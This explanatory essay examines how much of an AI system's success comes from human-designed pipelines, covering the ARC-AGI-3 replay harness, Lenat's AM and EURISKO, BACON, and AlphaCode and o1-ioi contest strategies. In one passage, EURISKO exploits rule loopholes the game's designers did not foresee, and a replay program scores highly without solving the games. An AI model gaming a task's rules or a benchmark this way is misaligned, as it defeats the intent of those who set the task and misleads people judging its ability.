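# Human-Designed Pipelines and the Credit for AI Achievements

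## What does it mean to say that a pipeline contains human intelligence?

AI systems that win contests or solve research problems usually combine a trained neural network with software built around it by engineers. The engineers break the task into steps, write the instructions, supply tools and decide which answers to submit. They often call this arrangement a pipeline. When a pipeline succeeds, some people take the success as evidence of what the network can do. Others reply that the engineers did the thinking beforehand and the software carried it out. This disagreement matters for judging how well AI copes with problems that nobody has prepared it for.

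One program fits the skeptical reading completely. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games on a grid of colored cells, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of AI tests. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Foundation published 25 of the games and held back 110. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). This works because the same moves in the same order always lead to the same ending. Anyone could build a similar program, since ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* came with 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing those 25 games.

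ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an entry from the Foundation itself, "Human Intelligence Harness," dated April 14, 2026, with a score of 95.3%. This is probably the same program or a close variant, though the Foundation does not say so there or explain the missing 4.7 points. The scoring penalizes extra moves, so a replay of someone who used extra moves could finish every game and still score below 100%. A replay would get the same score with any model, or with none, and it cannot play the 110 games that have no recordings.

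### Model, scaffold, harness, pipeline

Few real systems are that extreme, and the field has not settled on terms for classifying the rest. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) after one of its writers heard many different explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a conference. The glossary reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that calls the model and determines when to stop. It also acknowledges that the makers of popular products use "harness" for everything except the model.

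A *model* is the trained neural network alone, which a user reaches through an interface that takes input and returns output. A *scaffold*, in the broad sense, is all the code, prompts, tools and rules that people put around a model to make it perform a task. A *harness* is a scaffold that runs the model in a loop, giving it an observation, carrying out the action it chooses, and returning the result.

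The most important distinction is what the designers knew about the task. People build a *general-purpose harness* without knowledge of the task at hand and use it unchanged on many kinds of task. They build a *bespoke pipeline* for one task or contest, using their knowledge of that task to choose its steps and rules. Labels are a poor guide to which is which. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds across several benchmarks in 2026, warn that many of the "specialist" ones are quite general in design. A better guide is *task-specific content*, which is information in the scaffold that helps with one task or family of tasks and is useless elsewhere, such as everything in the replay program.

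### Five places where a designer's knowledge gets in

Suppose the organizers of a contest hand out short coded messages, such as QRRQ WD WHHP, and contestants have to recover the plain text. The organizers encode each message by writing the text backwards and then shifting every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. They change that number from message to message. A designer works this out by studying past contests and builds a pipeline around a language model.

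Whoever divides a problem into steps may already have made most of the discovery. A weak model can manage each step in "turn the message around, find the shift, undo the shift," but the list itself outlines the solution. "Make a plan, try it, check the result" contains no information about ciphers and would work equally well for a tax return. Real scaffolds often fix the division in advance. For example, DreamTeam, an entry on the community leaderboard, splits the work among six fixed roles. That fact alone doesn't show whether the roles reflect knowledge of the games or only a sensible way to organize work.

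Prompts can also contain human intelligence. Telling a model "these messages run backwards" gives it a finding, while telling it "check your work" does not. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning, makes this distinction in Communications of the ACM between prompts that add knowledge of the problem and prompts that exhort the model to try again. He worries most about a person who prompts repeatedly until the answer comes out right. He compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. A person who knows which answers are wrong can steer the model's guesses without intending to help.

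The designer's contribution is harder to see in tools and representations. The designer might give the model a function that prints a message under all 25 possible shifts, or write code that reverses the text before the model sees it, which removes half the puzzle. With only a plain Python interpreter, the model could write either function itself, but it would have to think of doing so.

Control flow, the rules for what happens when, can be general or specific to a task. "Retry until the budget runs out" works for any task, while "If no shift gives English, assume the organizers left this one unreversed and start over" comes from a trap in last year's contest. A leaderboard entry called Retrodict is closer to the general kind. It makes the model test each guess about a game's rules against the recorded history before making any moves, which is good practice in any game where moves count against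 the player.

Finally, the designer may select the outputs. If the model produces twenty candidate texts and the designer submits the one that makes sense, the designer has supplied the judgment the contest was testing. Kambhampati credits the human in the loop for the accuracy in such cases, and prefers an external program that can certify a correct answer. Such a checker can still be a large advantage, and in the cipher contest someone has to think of building it, but certifying an answer is different from finding one.

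In the strong version of all five, code reverses the message, prints the 25 shifts, and keeps the line with the most English words, MEET AT NOON, so the model has nothing left to do. Yet nobody stored that answer, and the pipeline will decode messages that no one has written yet, as long as the organizers keep enciphering them the same way. People who say a pipeline contains the solution might therefore mean at least two things. They might mean that it stores the answers, as the replay program does, or that it contains a method for finding them, as the cipher pipeline does. A method is much more useful in practice, but in both cases a person made the discovery before the run began.

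### The objection, premise by premise

The complaint about bespoke pipelines goes roughly like this:

1. Before the run, people who knew the task solved the hard part in advance.
2. They wrote what they had worked out into the scaffold.
3. The system succeeded because of that content. Take it out, and the same model fails.
4. So the model did only the part that remained, and the success is evidence only that it can do that part.
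5. A model is general to the extent that it copes with tasks nobody has worked out for it.
6. Therefore the result says little about the model's generality.

The conclusion is weaker than it often sounds in argument, because it does not imply that the model lacks generality. A model that picks MEET AT NOON out of a list might have cracked the code unaided if anyone had let it try.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims about a particular system, and they can be false even when the scaffold makes a large difference. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on held-back ARC-AGI-3 games under two harnesses. One let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. The engineers' choices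 about memory raised the best score by 37 points. But memory helps with nearly everything, and neither harness contained a rule, map or strategy for any game, so premise 2 is false of both.

Another reply to premise 4 is that the remaining part may be hard. A student who is told that a theorem can be proved by induction still has to find the proof. The more difficulty a hint removes, the stronger the objection, and that amount varies from case to case.

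The argument may also prove too much, since people designed every AI system and could therefore be credited with everything those systems do. The philosopher Ned Block faced this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), after imagining a machine whose programmers make an enormous but finite list of every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers."

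Block said the same does not go for every machine with intelligent makers. If engineers give a machine general means of learning and problem solving, the intelligence it then shows is its own, much as a child's is its own despite the parents' efforts. His lookup machine is different because a programmer thought of every clever pun it produces. We can therefore ask of any pipeline whether somebody thought of a particular result first. Somebody had thought of each move the replay program makes. Nobody had thought of MEET AT NOON, but somebody had thought of reversing the message. In Astra's case, nothing in either harness was written with the games in mind.

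Block also contrasted his machine with a two-way radio, where the person at the other end hears the question and answers it live. A designer who picks good outputs during a run is like that person, while a designer who wrote the rules beforehand is like Block's programmers. The first can handle surprises for as long as they stay involved, but the second's rules fail the first time something happens that they did not foresee.

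Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's lesson that one must look inside a system to judge its intelligence. He argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behavior counts against it, not the nature of its internal processes. This dispute is less pressing for pipelines because Block stipulated an entry for every possible conversation, and no real pipeline comes close to that. The replay program's behavior in a 26th game, for example, would be enough to expose it.

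### New to whom?

Whether a new game is a fair test depends on who it is new to. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first ARC puzzles, distinguished two kinds of generalization. *System-centric generalization* is the ability of a learning system to handle situations it has not encountered before. *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. Chollet noted that the two are equivalent if the developer is considered part of the system.

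The cipher pipeline shows why the difference matters. Every message in next year's contest is new to the system, but its designer knew in advance that reversing the text and trying all 25 shifts must succeed on any message the organizers make that way. Chollet would not call this generalization. He says that a sorting program someone has proved correct does not "generalize" to new lists either, because there is no uncertainty left for it to deal with. The pipeline's designer also removed the uncertainty beforehand, and a measure of generalization can reflect that only if it takes the designer into account.

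A score alone cannot show how much of a pipeline's performance comes from human intelligence, because that also depends on what the developer knew. When programmers study an intelligence test and code up the answers, Chollet writes, "it is the system developers who are solving the test problems." ARC Prize likewise says that if a system is given enough task-specific knowledge that a human test-taker would lack, its score measures the developer's cleverness. The Foundation's testing policy therefore tries to keep extra information and strategies from every test-taker, human or machine.

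Chollet's definition gets harder to apply when one group trains the model and another, often at a different company, builds the scaffold. The scaffold's designers may never have seen a task, even though the model's training data contained thousands of similar ones. Chollet saw that training data can "buy" skill just as hand-written rules can. He gives the example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored, which could master any video game given unlimited data while barely generalizing at all. A *held-out task* therefore has to be one that neither the model's trainers nor the scaffold's designers saw beforehand. That is difficult to guarantee with models that learn from much of the public internet.

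### Success, credit and generality

Reports of AI results tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the system succeeded, that the model deserves the credit, and that the ability is general.

Success is the easiest to establish, and sometimes it is enough. Chollet grants that performance on a task is a good measure when the task is the goal. Someone who just wants the messages decoded can be happy with the cipher pipeline, whoever had the idea.

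Deciding how much credit a model deserves requires comparing it with other models on the same scaffold. Coverage of GPT-6 Astra compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch story had done this. Under the same standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a huge gap but a much better guide to the difference between the models. A scaffold's share of the credit also has to be worked out separately for each model, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

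Even when a model deserves all the credit for a result, its ability may not be general. A model trained on a million reversed-and-shifted messages may decode QRRQ WD WHHP with no scaffold, then fail on the simplest code of another kind. To test whether the ability is general, the organizers have to change the puzzle. Suppose they swap neighboring letters instead of reversing the text. The bespoke pipeline will fail, however good the model inside it is. The same model in a general-purpose harness may or may not work out the new code, but its attempts would be evidence about the model.

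## How did earlier AI programs come under the same suspicion?

In the early 1970s, Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, built a program called Beings that could do only the job he had prepared it for. It consisted of about a hundred pieces of code that each imitated an expert, such as a psychologist or a specialist in programming loops, and the experts wrote software by discussing it. The software Lenat wanted them to write was Patrick Winston's well-known program for learning to recognize arches made of blocks. He first wrote the conversation the experts ought to have, then gave each expert the facts it needed for its lines. The conversation went perfectly and produced Winston's program. But the psychologist had only about ten facts, all of them about that job, and Beings couldn't write anything else. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of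 its Own*, that "knowing where you want to go, makes it too easy to get there."

He decided that his next program should have no fixed goal, and he chose mathematics because researchers in that field often play with ideas without one.

### AM and the path to numbers

Lenat (1976) started the program AM, short for Automated Mathematician, with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. He gave it no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept had about two dozen slots for information such as examples, definitions and generalizations, and most of them were empty. AM kept an agenda, a list of possible tasks with reasons for doing each one. It took the task with the best reasons, ran the heuristics that applied, and added any new tasks those heuristics suggested.

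One of AM's heuristics was to loosen any test that almost nothing passes. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few, so it loosened equality and got a test for whether two collections have the same length. It then went on to natural numbers, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic was to look at the inputs that give a function extreme values, which led AM to the numbers with the fewest divisors, roughly the primes. AM also conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

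The heuristics are suspicious because of where they came from. Lenat explained in his thesis that one can work backwards from a known discovery, reducing primes to divisors, divisors to multiplication, and so on down to sets. Someone who does this for many discoveries, writing down a rule wherever one is needed, can then run the rules forwards. But if the rules came from working backwards from primes, it's not very surprising that running them forwards leads to primes again.

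In *Evaluating AM* (1978), his own assessment of the program, Lenat warned that his heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path" to anything he already knew. He therefore set a stricter standard, counting an idea as new only if neither he nor the program's user had known it. Two ideas met this standard. The first was the class of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number (12, for example, has six). Lenat later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same class in 1915. The second was that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles of prime degree. Of AM's 200 or so new concepts, Lenat judged about 130 acceptable and about two dozen significant.

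Lenat also tried AM on plane geometry. After he added a couple of dozen geometric concepts, the program defined generalizations of equality such as congruent and similar triangles, and he found it almost as productive as before. This is some evidence that the heuristics could do more than lead AM to the primes, but not strong evidence, because Lenat chose the geometric concepts himself and AM went only one level beyond them.

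### What the published account left out

Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. They found that the thesis's description of a simple control loop did not quite match the rules in its appendix. For example, some rules applied only "after trying to" do something else, but Lenat had not described how the program kept track of earlier attempts. Lenat conceded that he had described the rules in too little detail, but maintained that the loop worked as he had said. Related rules often shared a single block of code, so the 243 rules in the appendix corresponded to about 150 in the program, some of them very large. A one-sentence rule in English could therefore stand for a lot of programming, and readers could not tell how much of a discovery was already in the code.

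Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a case like this at AM's most important step, the move from collections to numbers. He was then at MIT and had rebuilt parts of AM and its successor. The step depended on a rule called CANONIZE, which sounds very general. Given a strict test and a looser one, it looks for a standard form that makes any two things identical if they pass the looser test. AM applied it to "equal" and "same length" and got a procedure that replaced every item in a collection with the letter T, so three apples and three pears both became T T T. Lenat then named these strings of Ts "Numbers."

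According to Haase, the code for CANONIZE could handle only a few simple list changes, which Lenat had fixed in advance, and AM used the rule just once. A rule that works only for the step on which everything else depends is close to a stored answer.

Accounts differ even on how AM arrived at the primes. Johnson describes the rule about extremes, while Haase says that AM found that some factorizations are pairs and grouped the numbers that have them. Both accounts may be true of different runs. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM's behavior a success but its method a failure, because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

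### Lenat and Brown's explanation

AM's share of good concepts eventually fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, Johnson reports, and it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, and the program had moved on to numbers. If so, a program that could invent new heuristics should be able to keep finding good concepts. Building such a program was much harder than he had expected, and the difficulty led him to a new explanation of why AM had worked at all.

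*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which Lenat published with John Seely Brown in 1984, gives that explanation. AM represented its concepts as short programs in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by editing those programs. The Lisp test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items, then applies itself to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items, a small and almost mechanical edit, leaves a test that checks only whether both lists run out at the same time. That makes it a test for equal length, which is a real mathematical idea.

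Lenat thought such edits were often useful because Lisp is deeply related to mathematics. When he made the same kinds of edit to heuristics, which have no such relationship with Lisp, the results were nearly always useless and often worse.

This moves much of the credit to John McCarthy, who was outside the project and had built ties to mathematics into Lisp years earlier. Lenat could therefore have written perfectly general heuristics and still given his program a large advantage by choosing the language he normally used. Such help is easy to overlook because nobody intended it.

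### EURISKO's fleet

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts it could modify. He wrote them in a new language with dozens of slots, designed so that small edits would usually produce something meaningful. Its best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, though he had never played the game before the 1981 tournament.

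In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat is unusually open about the human contribution. He added 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, types of damage and the rules of play, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program then simulated battles, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into new design rules. After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results, removed the rules he thought were wrong, and rewarded the ones he liked. The project used 1,300 hours of computing, so he must have done this roughly a hundred times.

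Lenat concluded that the credit should be split "about 60/40%" between himself and EURISKO, with the larger share going to him, and added that neither could have won alone. The split was his judgment, but he could have tested it with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a system and measures how much performance changes. For example, he could have run EURISKO without the morning inspections, or designed a fleet himself using only the battle simulator.

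The details of the fleet are some evidence of who thought of what. Lenat's starting design was close to what most of the other players brought and to the optimum that the game's designers had calculated by computer. EURISKO's final fleet was different in almost every respect. It had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only 5, but by the end it had 46 left and the enemy had none.

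Some of the program's discoveries were loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which made the first hit harmless. Block's question was whether a programmer had thought of the result first, and here none had. The 146 concepts described how the game works, information every player gets from the rulebook, and Lenat's one strategic suggestion, the starting fleet, was misleading.

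The 1982 tournament came close to testing EURISKO on a changed puzzle. The organizers had altered the rules to close the loopholes, and Lenat told Johnson that the final version came out only a week or so before play. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but the program's more general rules still helped. One of them was to go almost, but not quite, to an extreme. It led to a ship with practically no defense, which filled a key role in the new fleet. So some of what EURISKO had learned carried over to the changed game, although Lenat was still guiding it.

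A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* thinks it likely that Lenat himself won the tournament and used EURISKO only for tedious calculations. The commenter admits to knowing nothing about the game, and the gap between the starting fleet and the winning one makes the claim hard to believe. Still, the account of who had which idea comes almost entirely from Lenat, and he inspected EURISKO's work so often that no one else can now separate his contribution from the program's.

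### BACON and Kepler's third law

In the late 1970s Pat Langley, later joined by Herbert Simon and others, developed BACON, a program that finds laws in tables of numbers. Its most famous result was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit. Its developers gave the program those two quantities for several planets. BACON follows a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. If a quantity stays constant, it reports a law.

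The example below uses real planets to show how little work this takes. Distances are multiples of Earth's distance from the sun, and periods are in years.

| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. That ratio falls as distance rises, so BACON multiplies it by distance and gets D²/P. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so in the third step BACON multiplies them and reaches the law that D³/P² is the same for every planet.

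Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, used BACON as an example of what they thought was wrong with much of AI. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, and he had to find out that distance and period were the quantities to compare. BACON's designers already knew this from his work. The critics thought the designers had relied on hindsight, though not deliberately.

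In BACON's defense, the same few rules also recovered other laws, including Boyle's law of gases and Ohm's law of electricity. The method is general in that it contains nothing about planets. However, its designers chose the variables in each case, and choosing them was a large part of the original discovery. BACON is good evidence that a simple search can find a formula once somebody has picked the right variables, but not that a program can pick them.

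### The dispute about analogies

Chalmers and his coauthors made the same complaint about the structure-mapping engine, a program for finding analogies that Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner built in the 1980s. One of its standard examples compares the solar system with an atom. A person first writes a description of each. For the solar system, they might write that the sun attracts the planet and is more massive than it, and that these facts cause the planet to revolve around the sun. They describe a nucleus and an electron in matching terms. The engine then lines up the relations in the two descriptions, ranking matches that preserve a connected system of facts above isolated resemblances. It matches the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. If the second description leaves out the cause, the engine can fill it in from the first.

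This procedure is sensible, but the descriptions make it look easier than it is. Countless things are true of the sun, such as its color, age and position in the galaxy. Someone who describes it in terms of mass, attraction and revolution, and uses the same words for the atom, has already seen most of the analogy.

The critics' argument can be set out in steps:

1. People understand a situation by forming a representation of it, which includes deciding what is relevant.
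2. What is relevant depends on the purpose, so the same situation needs different representations on different occasions.
3. When people draw an analogy, the comparison itself changes which features seem relevant.
4. So nobody can build one module that supplies finished representations and another that reasons about them.
5. A program that starts from hand-coded representations therefore skips the hard part, and adding a "representation module" later will not repair it.

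Chalmers and colleagues hold that the separation in step 4 is impossible "even in principle." Their alternative, a program called Copycat, builds its representation while it searches for the analogy. It solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Copycat may start by treating a string as separate letters, then regroup them as a sequence if the comparison requires it.

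Forbus and Gentner replied in 1998, with Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson. They defended dividing analogy into stages, such as retrieving a similar case, mapping one case onto the other, and identifying what they have in common. In their view, mapping works the same way whatever the subject. They pointed out that separate stages can still pass results back and forth, so a poor match can prompt a new description. Some of the engine's descriptions had also come from other programs rather than from people preparing examples. Copycat also has hand-built content, since its designers chose its concepts for a tiny world made of letters.

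The reply is a good objection to step 4. If stages can exchange results, comparison can affect representation without the two being inseparable. The point about Copycat is also fair, because the program builds representations from concepts its designers selected for one kind of puzzle, and that is a good deal of help.

But a weaker claim in step 5 still holds. Even if mapping is a separate and general ability, a successful analogy between hand-written descriptions is evidence only about mapping. The people who wrote the descriptions deserve the credit for deciding what mattered. A successful analogy between descriptions produced by another program is better evidence, as long as that program's builders did not have the analogy in mind.

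### Wishful mnemonics

Labels can make this kind of help harder to notice. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for program labels that overstate what the code does. He argued that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. He proposed calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands.

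The renaming test gives different results for different programs. If we take the name "Numbers" away from AM's strings of Ts, some arithmetic remains, since joining T T to T T T still gives T T T T T, but AM no longer seems to have a general idea of number. The structure-mapping engine finds exactly the same match if we replace "attracts" with R17 in both descriptions. This supports its builders' claim that mapping is general, but it also shows that the engine uses no knowledge of gravity.

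### What carries over to language models

The original complaint about hand-coding does not apply to language models. They take ordinary text as input, so nobody has to rewrite a chapter on astronomy as a list of relations before a model can compare it with a chapter on atoms. The model has to identify which of the thousands of statements matter. Success on this example would prove little, though, because many textbooks compare atoms to solar systems, so the comparison is probably in the training data.

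People can also prepare a problem without special notation. A prompt that contains only two columns, labeled "distance" and "period," gives a language model the same head start that BACON had. A person can give similar help through *formalization*, which means translating a problem from ordinary language into one that a proof program can process. When a scaffold reduces a game screen to a short list of important objects, the model doesn't have to work out which objects matter. A harder test would give the model many unsorted records from a field where nobody has found the law yet.

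A researcher who reads a model's overnight output, deletes the bad ideas and restarts it from the good ones is doing almost exactly what Lenat did in his morning inspections of EURISKO. A 60/40 estimate of how to split the credit would be just as hard to check.

McDermott's test needs more adjustment for scaffolds. Their parts often have names like "planner" and "critic," but each part may be just another request to the same model. Names in AM had no effect on what the code did, but a language model reads its instructions, so telling it that it is a critic can change its answer. Renaming the critic G0034 could therefore make the system work differently as well as remove a flattering label. A fairer test would keep the same number of requests, replace each role with a plain instruction such as "look for mistakes," and check whether the score changes.

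## Did hand-designed test-time strategies win the programming contests?

Nobody can rerun EURISKO's tournaments to see how it would have done without Lenat's morning inspections. Programming contests allow better comparisons, because a computer judges every answer and several developers have published their systems' scores with and without parts of the scaffold.

In a typical contest, competitors read a problem in ordinary language and write a program that solves it. The problem usually includes a few example tests, each with an input and its correct output. The judge runs the program on hidden tests to check whether it is correct and fast enough. Competitors get a limited number of tries or are penalized for wrong ones, so it matters which programs they submit. AI developers have therefore worked hard on the *test-time strategy*, the procedure a system applies after training to produce,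 check and select a model's answers.

### AlphaCode's million guesses

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first AI system to do about as well as an average human competitor in programming contests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on public code and then on about 13,000 old contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem, the model could write up to a million programs, and code around the model reduced these to ten submissions.

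AlphaCode's selection code first ran every program on the example tests and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. Thousands of programs often remained. A second model, trained to write test inputs, generated new ones, and the code clustered programs that gave the same outputs on them. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster.

Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of one or more neighboring numbers in a list. For the list 3, −1, 4, every surviving program answers 6. For a new input, −2, −5, some programs correctly answer −2, but others answer 0 because they start their running total at zero and never let it fall lower. AlphaCode puts these programs in different clusters so that it doesn't use all ten submissions on the same mistake. Starting with the largest cluster makes sense if correct programs all behave alike and incorrect ones fail in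 different ways.

AlphaCode entered ten simulated contests on Codeforces, a popular competition site, and on average finished ahead of about 46% of the participants. The filter was essential because without it, writing more programs didn't help. Ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a hundred. Clustering helped less, raising the largest model's success rate on the test problems from 27.7% to 29.6% with 100,000 programs per problem.

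Both steps only help to recognize a good answer once the model has written one. Neither contains a method for solving a problem, unlike the code that reversed messages in the cipher contest. AlphaCode's designers did put some knowledge of algorithms into the prompts. Codeforces labels its old problems with useful techniques, such as "greedy," but hides the labels during a contest. The designers added random labels from the 50 most common, which made the model try different techniques. These labels amount to a short list of what contests tend to reward, but they made little difference. In an ablation on a smaller model, labels and difficulty ratings together raised the success rate from 21.9% to 22.4%, within the margin of error.

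Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode with a "bespoke search and reranking mechanism." Like AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs per problem, filtered them on the example tests, clustered them and submitted ten. But it used a much better model, Gemini Pro, to write the programs, and a second copy of Gemini Pro, trained to estimate whether a program was correct, to choose the best one from each of the ten largest clusters. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and finished ahead of an estimated 85% of competitors.

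AlphaCode 2 also needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. Both systems filtered and clustered their programs, so most of the gain probably came from the model, its training data and the learned scorer, although the report has no ablation that separates their effects. When human programmers added filtering rules, the system passed the 90th percentile. Google DeepMind rightly reported this result separately, because the programmers gave live help, as Lenat did with his inspections.

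### How o1-ioi spent its fifty guesses

OpenAI built a more elaborate strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high school students. Contestants get six problems, each worth up to 100 points, over two five-hour days. Each problem consists of subtasks, which are often easier versions with smaller inputs. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask.

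OpenAI started from o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems. The resulting system was called o1-ioi. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe its strategy in enough detail to follow:

1. The engineers divided each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate statement for each one, leaving out information about the others.
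2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and others, called validators, to check that an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until it had 256.
4. It clustered programs that gave the same outputs on all 256 inputs.
5. It scored each program with a learned estimate of quality and took off points for errors on the generated inputs or failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The engineers tuned the penalties by simulating entries to earlier IOIs.
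6. It took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. When it solved a subtask, it moved on and used the solution to check programs for any harder subtask that included the solved one. If their outputs disagreed, it rejected them.

Much of this, including the division into subtasks, the penalties and the order of submission, is useful only in a contest scored like the IOI. But these parts deal with scoring and how to use 50 submissions. The model still had to find every algorithm, and it wrote its own tests.

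The system entered the 2024 contest live, and its developers later tried other ways of choosing submissions. They also ran o3, a newer model, on the same problems.

| System | How it chose what to submit | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Full strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection strategy | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | The 50 answers with the most reasoning | 50 | 395.64 |

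The strategy added 57 points over random choice, which brought o1-ioi to the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions and no selection strategy, o1-ioi just passed the gold medal threshold of about 360. So the model had written programs good enough for gold, but the strategy could pick out only some of them. The 57 points were a little more than a quarter of the 206-point gap between random choice and 10,000 submissions.

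Humans also contributed to the random score, because a specially trained model wrote those programs one subtask at a time. The 57 points therefore measure only the effect of the selection steps, and nobody has published a score for o1-ioi without the division into subtasks.

Most of the strategy's gain on Codeforces, which rates players much as chess does, came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Any human contestant also runs these examples before submitting. The ordinary o1 model had a rating of 1673, and extra training on code raised it to 1807. Filtering by the public tests added 285 points, for a rating of 2092, and the more elaborate parts of the strategy added only 122, for a final rating of 2214.

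### What replaced the strategy

OpenAI's engineers gave o3 the original problem statements, without dividing them up. They sampled 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most reasoning. With this simple rule, o3 scored 395.64, enough for gold under the normal submission limit. El-Kishky and colleagues write that o3 "does not depend on coding-specific test-time strategies defined by humans."

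o1-ioi and o3 differed in more than their test-time strategies, so the 182 points between them don't measure how much hand-designed strategies help. o3 was a stronger model with much more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers. The version of o3 that took the IOI problems also had more recent training data, though OpenAI says the data ended before the contest. Separating these effects would require running o3 with the elaborate strategy and o1-ioi with the simple rule. The results are good evidence that a strong enough model can win gold without elaborate selection, but o3 might have scored even higher with it.

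o3 didn't do without selection altogether. In its Codeforces tests, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 answers to each problem, and the system could submit ten. On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 were correct. Ten random picks would have had about a 5% chance of including one of them, yet the system solved the problem with no failed submissions. No engineer wrote rules for judging that program, but engineers did decide to train a judge and let it rank more than a thousand attempts.

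The model had also taken over some of the checking. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two on small random inputs. El-Kishky and colleagues say that such habits emerged from training and were not built into the scaffold. Human competitors have long used the same trick, so o3 may well have seen it in its training data. Still, o3 can now use it in other settings, whereas o1-ioi's 256 test inputs depended on a scaffold that engineers had built for the contest.

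### OpenAI's lightly scaffolded wins

A year later, OpenAI entered the IOI's online track without training a special model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the system would have placed sixth among 330 human contestants, under the same time and submission limits. It combined several general-purpose models, the best of which had recently reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another model and "a basic heuristic" selected the answers. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that by the next year the model alone might do better than any scaffold his team could design.

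The company made a stronger claim about its entry to the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three compete. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system chose its submissions "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever." The system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first try and the hardest on the ninth, while the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model decided which to submit. El-Kishky later confirmed that the models could also run code, though they had no internet access.

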